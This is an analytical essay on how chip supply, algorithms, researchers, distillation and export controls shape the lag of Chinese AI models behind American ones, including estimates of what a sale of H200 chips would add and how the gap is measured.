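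A lab keeps the three-month gain only as long as it has twice the compute it would otherwise have had. If a single batch of chips doubles a lab's compute, and its fleet would have grown 2.5-fold a year anyway, the batch adds only 40% after one year and 16% after two. With *G* = 12, the gain falls from 3.3 months to 1.6 and then to 0.7.

The formula assumes that *r* stays the same and that both labs use their chips equally well and divide their compute among uses in the same way. Above all, it assumes that efficiency gains spread freely and immediately between labs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may keep its methods and data secret, or develop methods that work only with its own models and hardware. If new methods took six months to reach a Chinese lab and efficiency tripled every year, the 11-month lag would grow to nearly 14. A Chinese lab with better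 methods than its rivals would have a shorter lag than the formula gives.

### Better algorithms as a substitute for compute

To make up for a tenfold shortage of compute through algorithms alone, a lab would need methods ten times as efficient as its rivals'. If efficiency triples each year, the lab would have to be about two years ahead of them. Some methods may also improve efficiency only when used with a lot of compute.

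Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small language models with and without some of the period's innovations, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most of the innovations gave less than a twofold gain. Together, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. This included the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use.

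The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gave a ratio of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and the smaller innovations a factor of 2.6. The combined factor in the paper's current version is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the Transformer and the new rule, whose benefits depend on the size of the training run. For a run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the combined factor might be as low as 20.

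If new methods follow this pattern, a lab with little compute gains less from them than a larger rival does. In the extreme case, all efficiency gains come from scale, so a follower can advance only by adding chips. The lag formula then becomes ln(*r*) divided by the logarithm of growth in physical compute alone. With fourfold growth, a lab with a tenth of the compute would be 20 months behind instead of 11, and doubling its compute would gain six months instead of three.

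The evidence for this extreme case is thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the results for 2023 extrapolate the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Chinese labs adopted the Transformer long ago, so the relevant question for them is whether the methods that labs are discovering now depend on scale in the same way. The study stops in 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning and has no experiments on data.

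Data may account for much of the progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares improvements in model design, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, with improvements in public training text since 2019. It finds that better data mattered more, but warns against the "naive interpretation" that work on models was unimportant. Epoch AI also thinks that better data explains why models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. A lab with few chips can use well-filtered public text as freely as any other lab.

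The history may also be a poor guide to what a lab with few chips would discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. Labs that expected to stay small would have had more reason to look for methods that help small models. Chinese labs might therefore find ways to save computing power that American labs overlook, at least until the Chinese labs publish them.

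### Researchers as a substitute for compute

A lab short of chips might also hire more people to design better experiments and choose among them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well this works from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They asked whether AI systems doing research could speed up AI development without more chips, but the same estimate applies to human researchers.

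Their method uses the fact that compute became much cheaper over the period while salaries rose. If labs can easily replace people with compute, they should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. The estimated equation is

ln(compute per employee) = *σ* × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. They are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If *σ* is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without extra compute.

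Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 from this equation, which implies that researchers and compute are good substitutes. They then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment takes more compute. This version gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The difference matters a great deal for a lab with a tenth of its rival's research compute and the same number of researchers. If the formula gives both inputs equal weight, an elasticity of 2.58 would put the lab's research effort at 46% of its rival's, and it could catch up by employing 2.5 times as many researchers. With an elasticity of zero, its research effort would be 10% of its rival's, and hiring more researchers would not raise it.

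Neither estimate is reliable enough to decide between these cases. The data consist of 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute in the companies' published training runs. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on its final runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed.

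The second version is also less discouraging for small labs. A lab that trains models a tenth as large as its rival's needs only a tenth of the research compute to run as many experiments at its own scale. Its shortage of compute severely limits it only when it tries to match its rival's largest models.

### What Chinese researchers say limits them

At a summit hosted by Tsinghua University in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent," according to Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that he called computing scale China's biggest disadvantage and said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation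 between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he says Chinese labs use most of their compute to deliver current projects, while OpenAI has plenty left for exploring new designs. He also thought that scarcity forced Chinese teams to improve their algorithms and infrastructure.

Tang Jie of Z.ai warned at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Lin stepped down from Qwen in March, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported.

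DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on V3.2 is more cautious than these remarks. It attributes only the gaps in the model's knowledge to limited training compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, went further at a meeting with investors in May 2026. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he said, according to minutes quoted by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that Liang put China's lag at six to 18 months and attributed it mainly to computing power, not talent.

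A transcript of the meeting leaked on July 23, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is authentic, but the newsletter writer Linas found that its pricing figures fit ones DeepSeek had published earlier. Liang was raising money, so he had a reason to describe the gap as one that money could close. He was also optimistic about Chinese chips, according to Wallstreetcn's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*.

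The two men's figures roughly agree. If American labs have ten to 100 times as much compute, as Lin said, the formula with *G* = 12 gives a lag of 11 to 22 months. Liang's lag of six to 18 months would mean American labs have about 3.5 to 42 times as much. This is weak support for the formula, since neither man's figure is precise and Liang didn't attribute the whole lag to compute.

Chinese AI practitioners still described compute as a problem at a large industry conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* calls it a real constraint with real workarounds, and reports that practitioners repeatedly said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones.

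### Talent, data and money

Talent seems to be the least serious of the other limits. Liang and McGuire both give little weight to it as a limit, and Liang described DeepSeek's staff, perhaps too modestly, as a random group of ordinary people.

Data is harder to separate from compute and money. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's method of having agents write and check tasks needs fewer paid experts but more chips. A lab that can get a stronger model's answers can train on them (distillation), which requires fewer experts and chips.

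Lack of money would hold back the startups even if they could buy any chip. In August 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together had annualized revenue of about $2 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic had more than $100 billion, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and was trying to raise the same amount again. Liang reportedly hoped to spend the money within six months. The two rounds together would cover less than a third of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

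A shortage of good chips also reduces how much computing power a lab can buy with its money. $7.4 billion would buy 185,000 of Nvidia's B300s at about $40,000 each, equal to some 425,000 H100s in FP8. It would buy about 210,000 of Huawei's 950DTs at the $35,000 Huawei was asking in September, equal to only 106,000 H100s. DeepSeek's money would therefore buy about four times as much computing power if it could get B300s at American prices. But it couldn't legally import them, and either purchase would leave nothing for data centers or electricity.

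China's largest technology companies have much more to spend than DeepSeek. By Huxiu's count, Tencent and Alibaba together spent about 120 billion yuan (roughly $18 billion) on AI capital investment in a single quarter of 2026, more than DeepSeek hoped to raise in its two rounds combined. These companies are therefore more likely to run short of chips than of money, although the spending has strained their cash flow and Alibaba planned to sell new shares to help pay for it.

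## What a large sale of American chips would add

By the lag formula, the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would have advanced Chinese AI as a whole by about three weeks. A startup that got a tenth of them could have gained more than six months. The H200 is the best test case for a large sale because Washington approved its export and several groups estimated how many China might buy.

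### Forecasts of a large sale

In December 2025 IFP modeled nine scenarios for H200 exports, which differ in how much Chinese companies want to buy and whether extra H200s take factory capacity away from Blackwells. IFP assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much as they would have on a cut-down Blackwell, but get only 70% as much compute for the money. It also allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese government subsidies. The table shows how much new AI compute the United States would get in 2026, as a multiple of China's.

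| Scenario | Labs work in FP8 | American labs use FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 exports, smallest effect | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited H200 exports, largest effect | 1.3 | 2.1 |

In every scenario, China gets at least five times as much new compute as it would without exports. But the ratios count only chips made in 2026, not those that Chinese companies already own or rent abroad, so the total compute available to these companies would increase by a much smaller factor.

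IFP also estimated that a training cluster built from H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally fast one built from B300s. Matching one eight-chip B300 server in FP8 takes 2.25 H200 servers, which cost 23% more in total, judging by cloud rental prices. Networking costs rise with the number of chips, so they are 2.25 times as high, and the H200s use 1.52 times as much power. Servers typically make up 71% of a cluster's cost, networking 19% and energy 10%, so the relative cost is

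0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45.

A Chinese company could afford that premium, especially with a subsidy. But if American labs learn to train in FP4, the H200 cluster would, by the same calculation, cost more than four times as much as a B300 cluster of equal speed. For inference, IFP estimates that the H200 cluster would cost between about the same and five times as much, depending on the work.

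McGuire estimated that a sale of three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This still looks right for the near term, since they would equal more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, with nearly three times the computing power of xAI's Colossus, the largest AI data center when McGuire was writing.

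The January 2026 rule does not allow a sale that large, because it caps shipments of each chip to China at half the number American customers have bought. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calculates that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s, since Nvidia had sold about two million, roughly 85% of them to American customers. A similar chip from AMD would bring the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents.

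CNAS thought this was about twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from IAPS, another American think tank, estimated that the sale would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over the projected level for the year. CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* gave the same percentage for a sale of one million H200s. These figures assume that China would make the equivalent of only about 400,000 H200s in 2026. If Chinese chipmakers made 1.1 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, the maximum sale would add about 80% to the year's domestic output.

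### The gain in months

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the chips in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. Chinese companies had the use of roughly 3.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including about a million rented abroad. Adding 600,000 would raise that to 4.5 million. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year (*G* = 12), the gain is

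ln(4.5 ÷ 3.9) ÷ ln(12) ≈ 0.058 years,

or about 0.7 months. McGuire's figure of 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, combined with threefold growth in efficiency, gives a *G* of 12.6 and almost the same answer. Slower growth at the frontier makes the chips worth more.

| Sale | H200-equivalents | Increase in China's compute | Months gained if *G* = 12 | Months gained if *G* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
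| Chinese import approvals discussed in July | 200,000 | 5% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chips held in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 15% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Most the US rule allows | 890,000 | 23% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| McGuire's scenario | 3 million | 77% | 2.8 | 4.3 |

The calculation treats all chips as equally useful, which probably understates the effect on training, because labs still prefer Nvidia's chips for that. If only the roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents of American compute counted, another 600,000 would be worth 1.3 months instead of 0.7. The November rule on rented chips also makes the H200s more valuable. If Chinese companies lost all of the million H100-equivalents they rent, the chips in Hong Kong could replace 60% of them.

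A single lab could gain far more. Suppose a startup has 20,000 H200s, the reported size of the cluster Alibaba provides to Moonshot, and gets 60,000 more from Hong Kong. Its compute quadruples, which is worth 6.7 months if *G* is 12 and 10 months if *G* is 5. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek level with xAI's Colossus 2 as it stood in March 2026. The chips in Hong Kong would be enough for two clusters of that size.

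The result for the single lab may be the better guide to when China's best model will arrive, because one lab trains that model. If Beijing gave most of the chips to the leading lab, China's frontier could advance by several months even though national compute rose by only 15%. If most of the chips went to companies that already had a lot of compute, the gain might be tiny. Another 10,000 H200s would gain the startup two months, but would gain ByteDance only two or three days if its largest overseas cluster already has 575,000 H100-equivalents.

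These gains would take time to appear, since a lab has to install the chips and then train models on them. They also depend on the lab having enough money, electricity and engineers to use the new chips as efficiently as its existing ones. A startup that suddenly quadrupled its fleet would probably not manage that at first.

### What happened to the H200s in 2026

The US government arranged to collect its 25% share of the proceeds as an import duty. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the export rule requires testing in the United States, so chips bound for China have to enter the US first. CNAS suggests routing the chips this way may help the government get around the constitutional restriction on taxing exports. The proclamation that set the duty is dated January 14, 2026, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

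Modern Diplomacy's *U.S. Greenlights Nvidia AI Chip Exports to China in Major Policy Shift* (2026) reported in January that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s and that Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Beijing never announced a formal ban. In January, according to CNAS, customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while the government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary." It also discussed exemptions for universities and for research and development. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and it wanted companies to turn first to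 Chinese processors for inference.

Some H200s did reach China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, although it had assumed none in its August forecast. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, or about 2% of China's compute. Under the lag formula with a *G* of 12, they would move China as a whole forward by three days.

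On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The US government had issued its remote-access rule the day before, but Beijing's refusal to admit large shipments would have been reason enough to stop.

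The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported less than $3.4 billion in H200 sales to China in the six months to October. For 600,000 chips, that would be under $6,000 each, half the price of the much weaker H20. Most of the chips may therefore still have belonged to Nvidia, or to a server maker or trader whose purchases Nvidia did not count as Chinese. The count comes from two unnamed people and may also be too high.

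### What Beijing's refusal shows

Beijing's refusal is poor evidence that Chinese labs don't need the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Enough Huawei 950DTs to match one H200's peak speed would cost about $70,000, without servers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. These cards are weaker, but US rules allow the companies to buy them.

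Companies reacted in much the same way when the United States restricted rented chips. According to Kok and colleagues, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the reduced access to compute "sets everyone back in China." Tencent warned that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data center plans.

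The July guidance suggests that the government knew this, since officials would have had no reason to allow the H200 for training in particular if they thought it useless. The policy seems intended to protect Huawei's sales where Ascends already work reasonably well, while giving labs some American chips for the work Ascends do worst. ABC News cites a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei's would rise to about 50%.

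Bargaining may explain part of the refusal. McGuire expected China's need for compute to outweigh its resistance, and CNAS thought ambiguity gave Beijing leverage before a planned summit with Trump. The summit took place in May, but Beijing was still holding back large shipments in November. It may have been saving the issue for the leaders' next meeting that month or hoping for an offer of Blackwells. Still, bargaining seems less likely to explain a refusal that has lasted eleven months while companies pay triple for servers.

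Beijing most likely refused the H200s because it was willing to accept somewhat slower progress in return for less dependence on American suppliers. If the estimate of three weeks is about right, the delay to the country as a whole was modest, though some labs may have lost months. Refusing the chips was also easier while Chinese companies were renting a million H100-equivalents abroad. If the new US rule cuts off much of that supply in 2027 and Beijing still keeps the H200s out, the delay will be much longer.

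### If the chips go to inference, replace Ascends or arrive late

Chinese companies might use H200s to serve customers instead of developing models. The chip suits this work because of its high memory bandwidth. By that measure, the 600,000 in Hong Kong equal about 870,000 H100s, or nearly three-quarters of Huawei's 2026 output. IAPS calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. Serving customers would speed up research only indirectly, by bringing in revenue or freeing other chips for experiments. If half of the 600,000 served extra customers and freed no chips for research, the national gain would fall from three weeks to about 11 days. Beijing's guidance makes such use less likely because it reserves H200s for training.

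H200s would add their full compute to China's total unless Huawei made fewer chips as a result. A company with a fixed budget might buy fewer Ascends if it bought H200s, but Ascends are so scarce that another customer would take the ones it gave up. There is little sign that Huawei would cut production. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and IFP cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would increase its production of Ascend dies by about 2.75 times during 2026.

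Legal H200s are more likely to replace smuggled chips. A company that can buy an H200 with a warranty has little reason to pay a smuggler three times last year's price for one. IFP still expected some smuggling of Blackwells, which are faster and which China could not buy legally. If a third of the H200s in Hong Kong replaced chips that smugglers would otherwise have brought in, the net addition would be 400,000 chips and the gain would be about two weeks.

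Age is a more serious problem, although H200s are not yet obsolete. IFP found that recent generations of AI chips were used for frontier training for about four years. It expected Hopper chips to stay relevant throughout 2026, and thought the H200 might last well beyond that because it is a newer version. Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year, which may shorten the time chips stay useful for frontier training. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, according to Epoch AI.

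For a Chinese lab that can't get Rubins, the alternative is a Huawei chip. When IFP and McGuire were writing in December 2025, Huawei planned nothing to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026, Reuters reported, Huawei moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027. On paper, that chip has about the same arithmetic speed as the H200. The H200 would still be useful while the 960DT is scarce, but each batch would help less the later it arrived. 600,000 H200s would have added 21% to China's compute at the start of 2026, a gain of 0.9 months, but only 15% at the end of the year. If China's compute grows by 40% in 2027, as it did in 2026 by these rough estimates, the same chips would add 11% at the end of 2027, a gain of about two weeks.

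## How Chinese models have fared as access changed

If American chips speed up Chinese AI a great deal, Chinese models should fall further behind when access tightens and catch up when it loosens. So far the gap hasn't followed the export rules. It narrowed during 2026, when few American chips entered China legally. But it may still have followed the supply of chips, because Chinese labs were renting more American chips abroad.

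### How researchers measure the gap

To estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones, researchers usually combine many benchmarks into one score, take the best Chinese model, and check how long ago an American model first reached its score. Epoch AI has done this for every day since 2023 with its own index, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The largest gap it found was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

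CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April with a method borrowed from school exams. Models are the students and benchmark tasks are the questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had between 12 and 13 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

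DeepSeek also estimated V4's lag itself, as Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* reported.

Other researchers compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the American ones closed, but it leaves out some strong closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the day a closed model first matched its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the nonprofit METR. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long, and that length doubles every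 5.5 months, which implies a lag of about 4.4 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tracks the gap in cyberattack skills.

| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
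| DeepSeek | V4 and American models | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyberattack skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 and closed models | When K3's weights came out | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | November 4, 2026 | 64 days |

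Raschka's figures are the shortest partly because they measure the lag on release day, when a lab is closest to the frontier. The lag then grows by a day every day until the lab releases its next model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out but 93 days behind on December 3. If a lab releases a model every four months, its average lag is about two months longer than its lag on release day. Raschka's figures are therefore compatible with an average gap of four or five months.

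Estimates of how far V4 trails American models differ mainly because they use different tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, CAISI found V4 about equal to American models that were two months old. On CAISI's own set, it was about equal to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. The eight-month estimate is more reliable because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were not public.

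### Where Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro stand

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026. According to the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 also ranked third on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind those two models.

K3 did much worse in a joint British and American test of cyberattack skills, scoring 32.2% overall while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

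Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On December 3 it led all open-weight models with 337 points on the index Raschka used, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. UK AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. That puts K3.1 Pro four or five months behind in cyberattack skills, about twice its lag on general benchmarks. Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model, and neither it nor K3.1 Pro completed the hardest of the simulated attacks.

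### The gap and the rules

The United States stopped sales of the H800 to China in October 2023 and of the H20 in April 2025. In December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old, on Epoch AI's index. That lag was slightly longer than the seven-month average, as one would expect if losing the H20 hurt Chinese developers. But after the 2023 restriction the gap had shrunk considerably from 14 months, and it narrowed again in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, reached 151.6 on the index, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten five months earlier. By September 1, according to Mozilla, the best open model was five points behind the closed leader, compared with an average of eight points earlier in the year.

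ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a similar trend, citing Bloomberg Intelligence. The performance gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. A gap measured in percent is harder to interpret than one measured in months, because benchmark scores bunch together once the leading models can solve most of the benchmark.

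The lag formula predicts a wider gap for 2026. By the estimates given earlier, China's total compute grew by about 40% during the year, while OpenAI's was on course to reach about 4.5 times its starting level. The ratio of OpenAI's compute to China's would then have risen by a factor of 3.2, which adds more than five months to the lag with *G* = 12. The measured gap shrank instead, so either national compute is a poor measure of what the leading Chinese lab had, or something besides compute was helping the lab.

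Cycles in research may also explain some of the narrowing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, an American lab jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. The time open models took to match the first closed model of an era halved from each era to the next. If this account is right, the gap can widen or narrow for reasons unrelated to chips, so a change soon after a new export rule is weak evidence about that rule's effect.

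Good chips also don't guarantee a leading model. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, but its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in December 2026. That put the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one. Amazon may have used less compute for Ergo than Moonshot used for K3.1 Pro, so the comparison is better evidence of the companies' priorities than of the effect of chips.

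### A large gap in compute and a small one in models

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. With *G* = 12, the formula gives a lag of 13 months for a lab with a sixteenth of the frontier's compute, but K2 Thinking was just under seven months behind on Epoch AI's index.

Faster progress in algorithms could account for most of the difference. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. That would make *G* about 50, and the formula would then give a lag of a little over eight months. Epoch AI also calls its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative. A discrepancy remains, but it may be smaller than a comparison of compute budgets suggests.

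#### Distillation

Distillation could help a lab catch up with little compute of its own, because the lab trains on answers from a model that someone else paid to develop. In July, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of using restricted chips and of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that he presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had been used to train K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had time to use them. China's foreign ministry had called similar American accusations in April "groundless."

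Going by Raschka's figures, Fable 5 came out around June 9, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That was too late for its answers to contribute much to K3's pre-training, but they could have contributed to post-training, which needs far less data. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about a thousandth of V4-Pro's pre-training data but a great deal for post-training.

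If distillation is the main explanation, Chinese models should gain new abilities only after an American model has shown them, and they should rarely take the lead. The gap should widen when American companies block suspicious accounts or keep their best models private, and chip supply should have little effect on it. Epoch AI's finding that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American fits this. But Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding in June, which would be hard to do by copying alone. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts say this is not the only reason the gap has narrowed.

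Distillation also makes it harder to tell how much American chips help Chinese labs, because a lab that trains on Claude's answers benefits indirectly from the chips Anthropic used, even if it owns none itself. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese labs achieve with domestic compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States, and count both distillation and smuggled chips as American help.

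#### Published methods

Published methods make the gap shorter than it would be if every lab kept its work secret. They can't explain why the gap is shorter than the formula predicts, because the formula already assumes that new methods reach every lab at once. If published methods matter a lot, the gap should grow as American labs publish less and be longest for methods that are hard to infer from a finished model.

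#### Concentration of chips on a few projects

A single well-supplied lab is enough to produce China's best model. Moonshot could put most of its chips into one flagship model, while an American company with many more chips also serves hundreds of millions of users and develops several kinds of model. The gap between the leading labs in computing power for research may therefore be much smaller than the gap between the two countries in total computing power. If so, the chip shortage should show up outside the flagship model, in fewer products, slower service and fewer experiments with new designs. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July, which is consistent with this.

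Concentration can't explain everything, since the sixteenfold difference between GPT-5 and K2 Thinking is already a difference between two models.

#### American chips despite the controls

DeepSeek apparently started V4 on Blackwell chips, and Moonshot reportedly trained K3 partly on them. If Chinese labs kept up because they could still get such chips, export rules were a poor measure of their access, and the gap could narrow in a year when the law allowed them very little access. If this explanation is right, the gap should widen once the chips really become unavailable. Of the possible explanations, this one most favors the view that American chips matter, because it implies that Chinese labs never had to do without them.

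Access to Nvidia chips, like the concentration of chips, explains more about a lab's total computing power than about the size of a single training run. The estimated arithmetic needed to train Moonshot's K2 Thinking is the same whoever made the chips. Extra Nvidia chips would have helped mainly by letting Moonshot run more experiments beforehand.

#### Unreleased models and tests that miss weaknesses

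The true gap may also be longer than the measured one, because American labs may keep strong models private for months. Raschka warns that labs may have reached these scores earlier. If American companies hold their models back three months longer than Chinese companies do, a measured gap of three months is really six. The measured gap should then jump whenever an American lab releases a model it has been holding.

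Chinese models can look better on benchmarks than they are if their developers tune them to well-known tests. In that case, they should trail American models slightly on public benchmarks and by more on private tests, long tasks and less common subjects. This prediction has held up well. DeepSeek's V4 looked two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. K3 came third on a general index but scored less than half the top American models' average in cyberattack skills.

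Five to eight months is therefore a better estimate than Raschka's two or three of the gap that a shortage of compute has to explain. Given fast progress in algorithms, a sixteenfold difference in compute could produce a gap of about that size even without distillation. Distillation probably narrows the gap further, but no published evidence shows by how much. The small gap is thus poor evidence that chips hardly matter.

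### November 2026 as an experiment

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the closest thing to an experiment, because it came suddenly and applied to one source of chips, which had supplied nearly a third of Chinese firms' AI compute. Within days, several companies described what they expected to lose.

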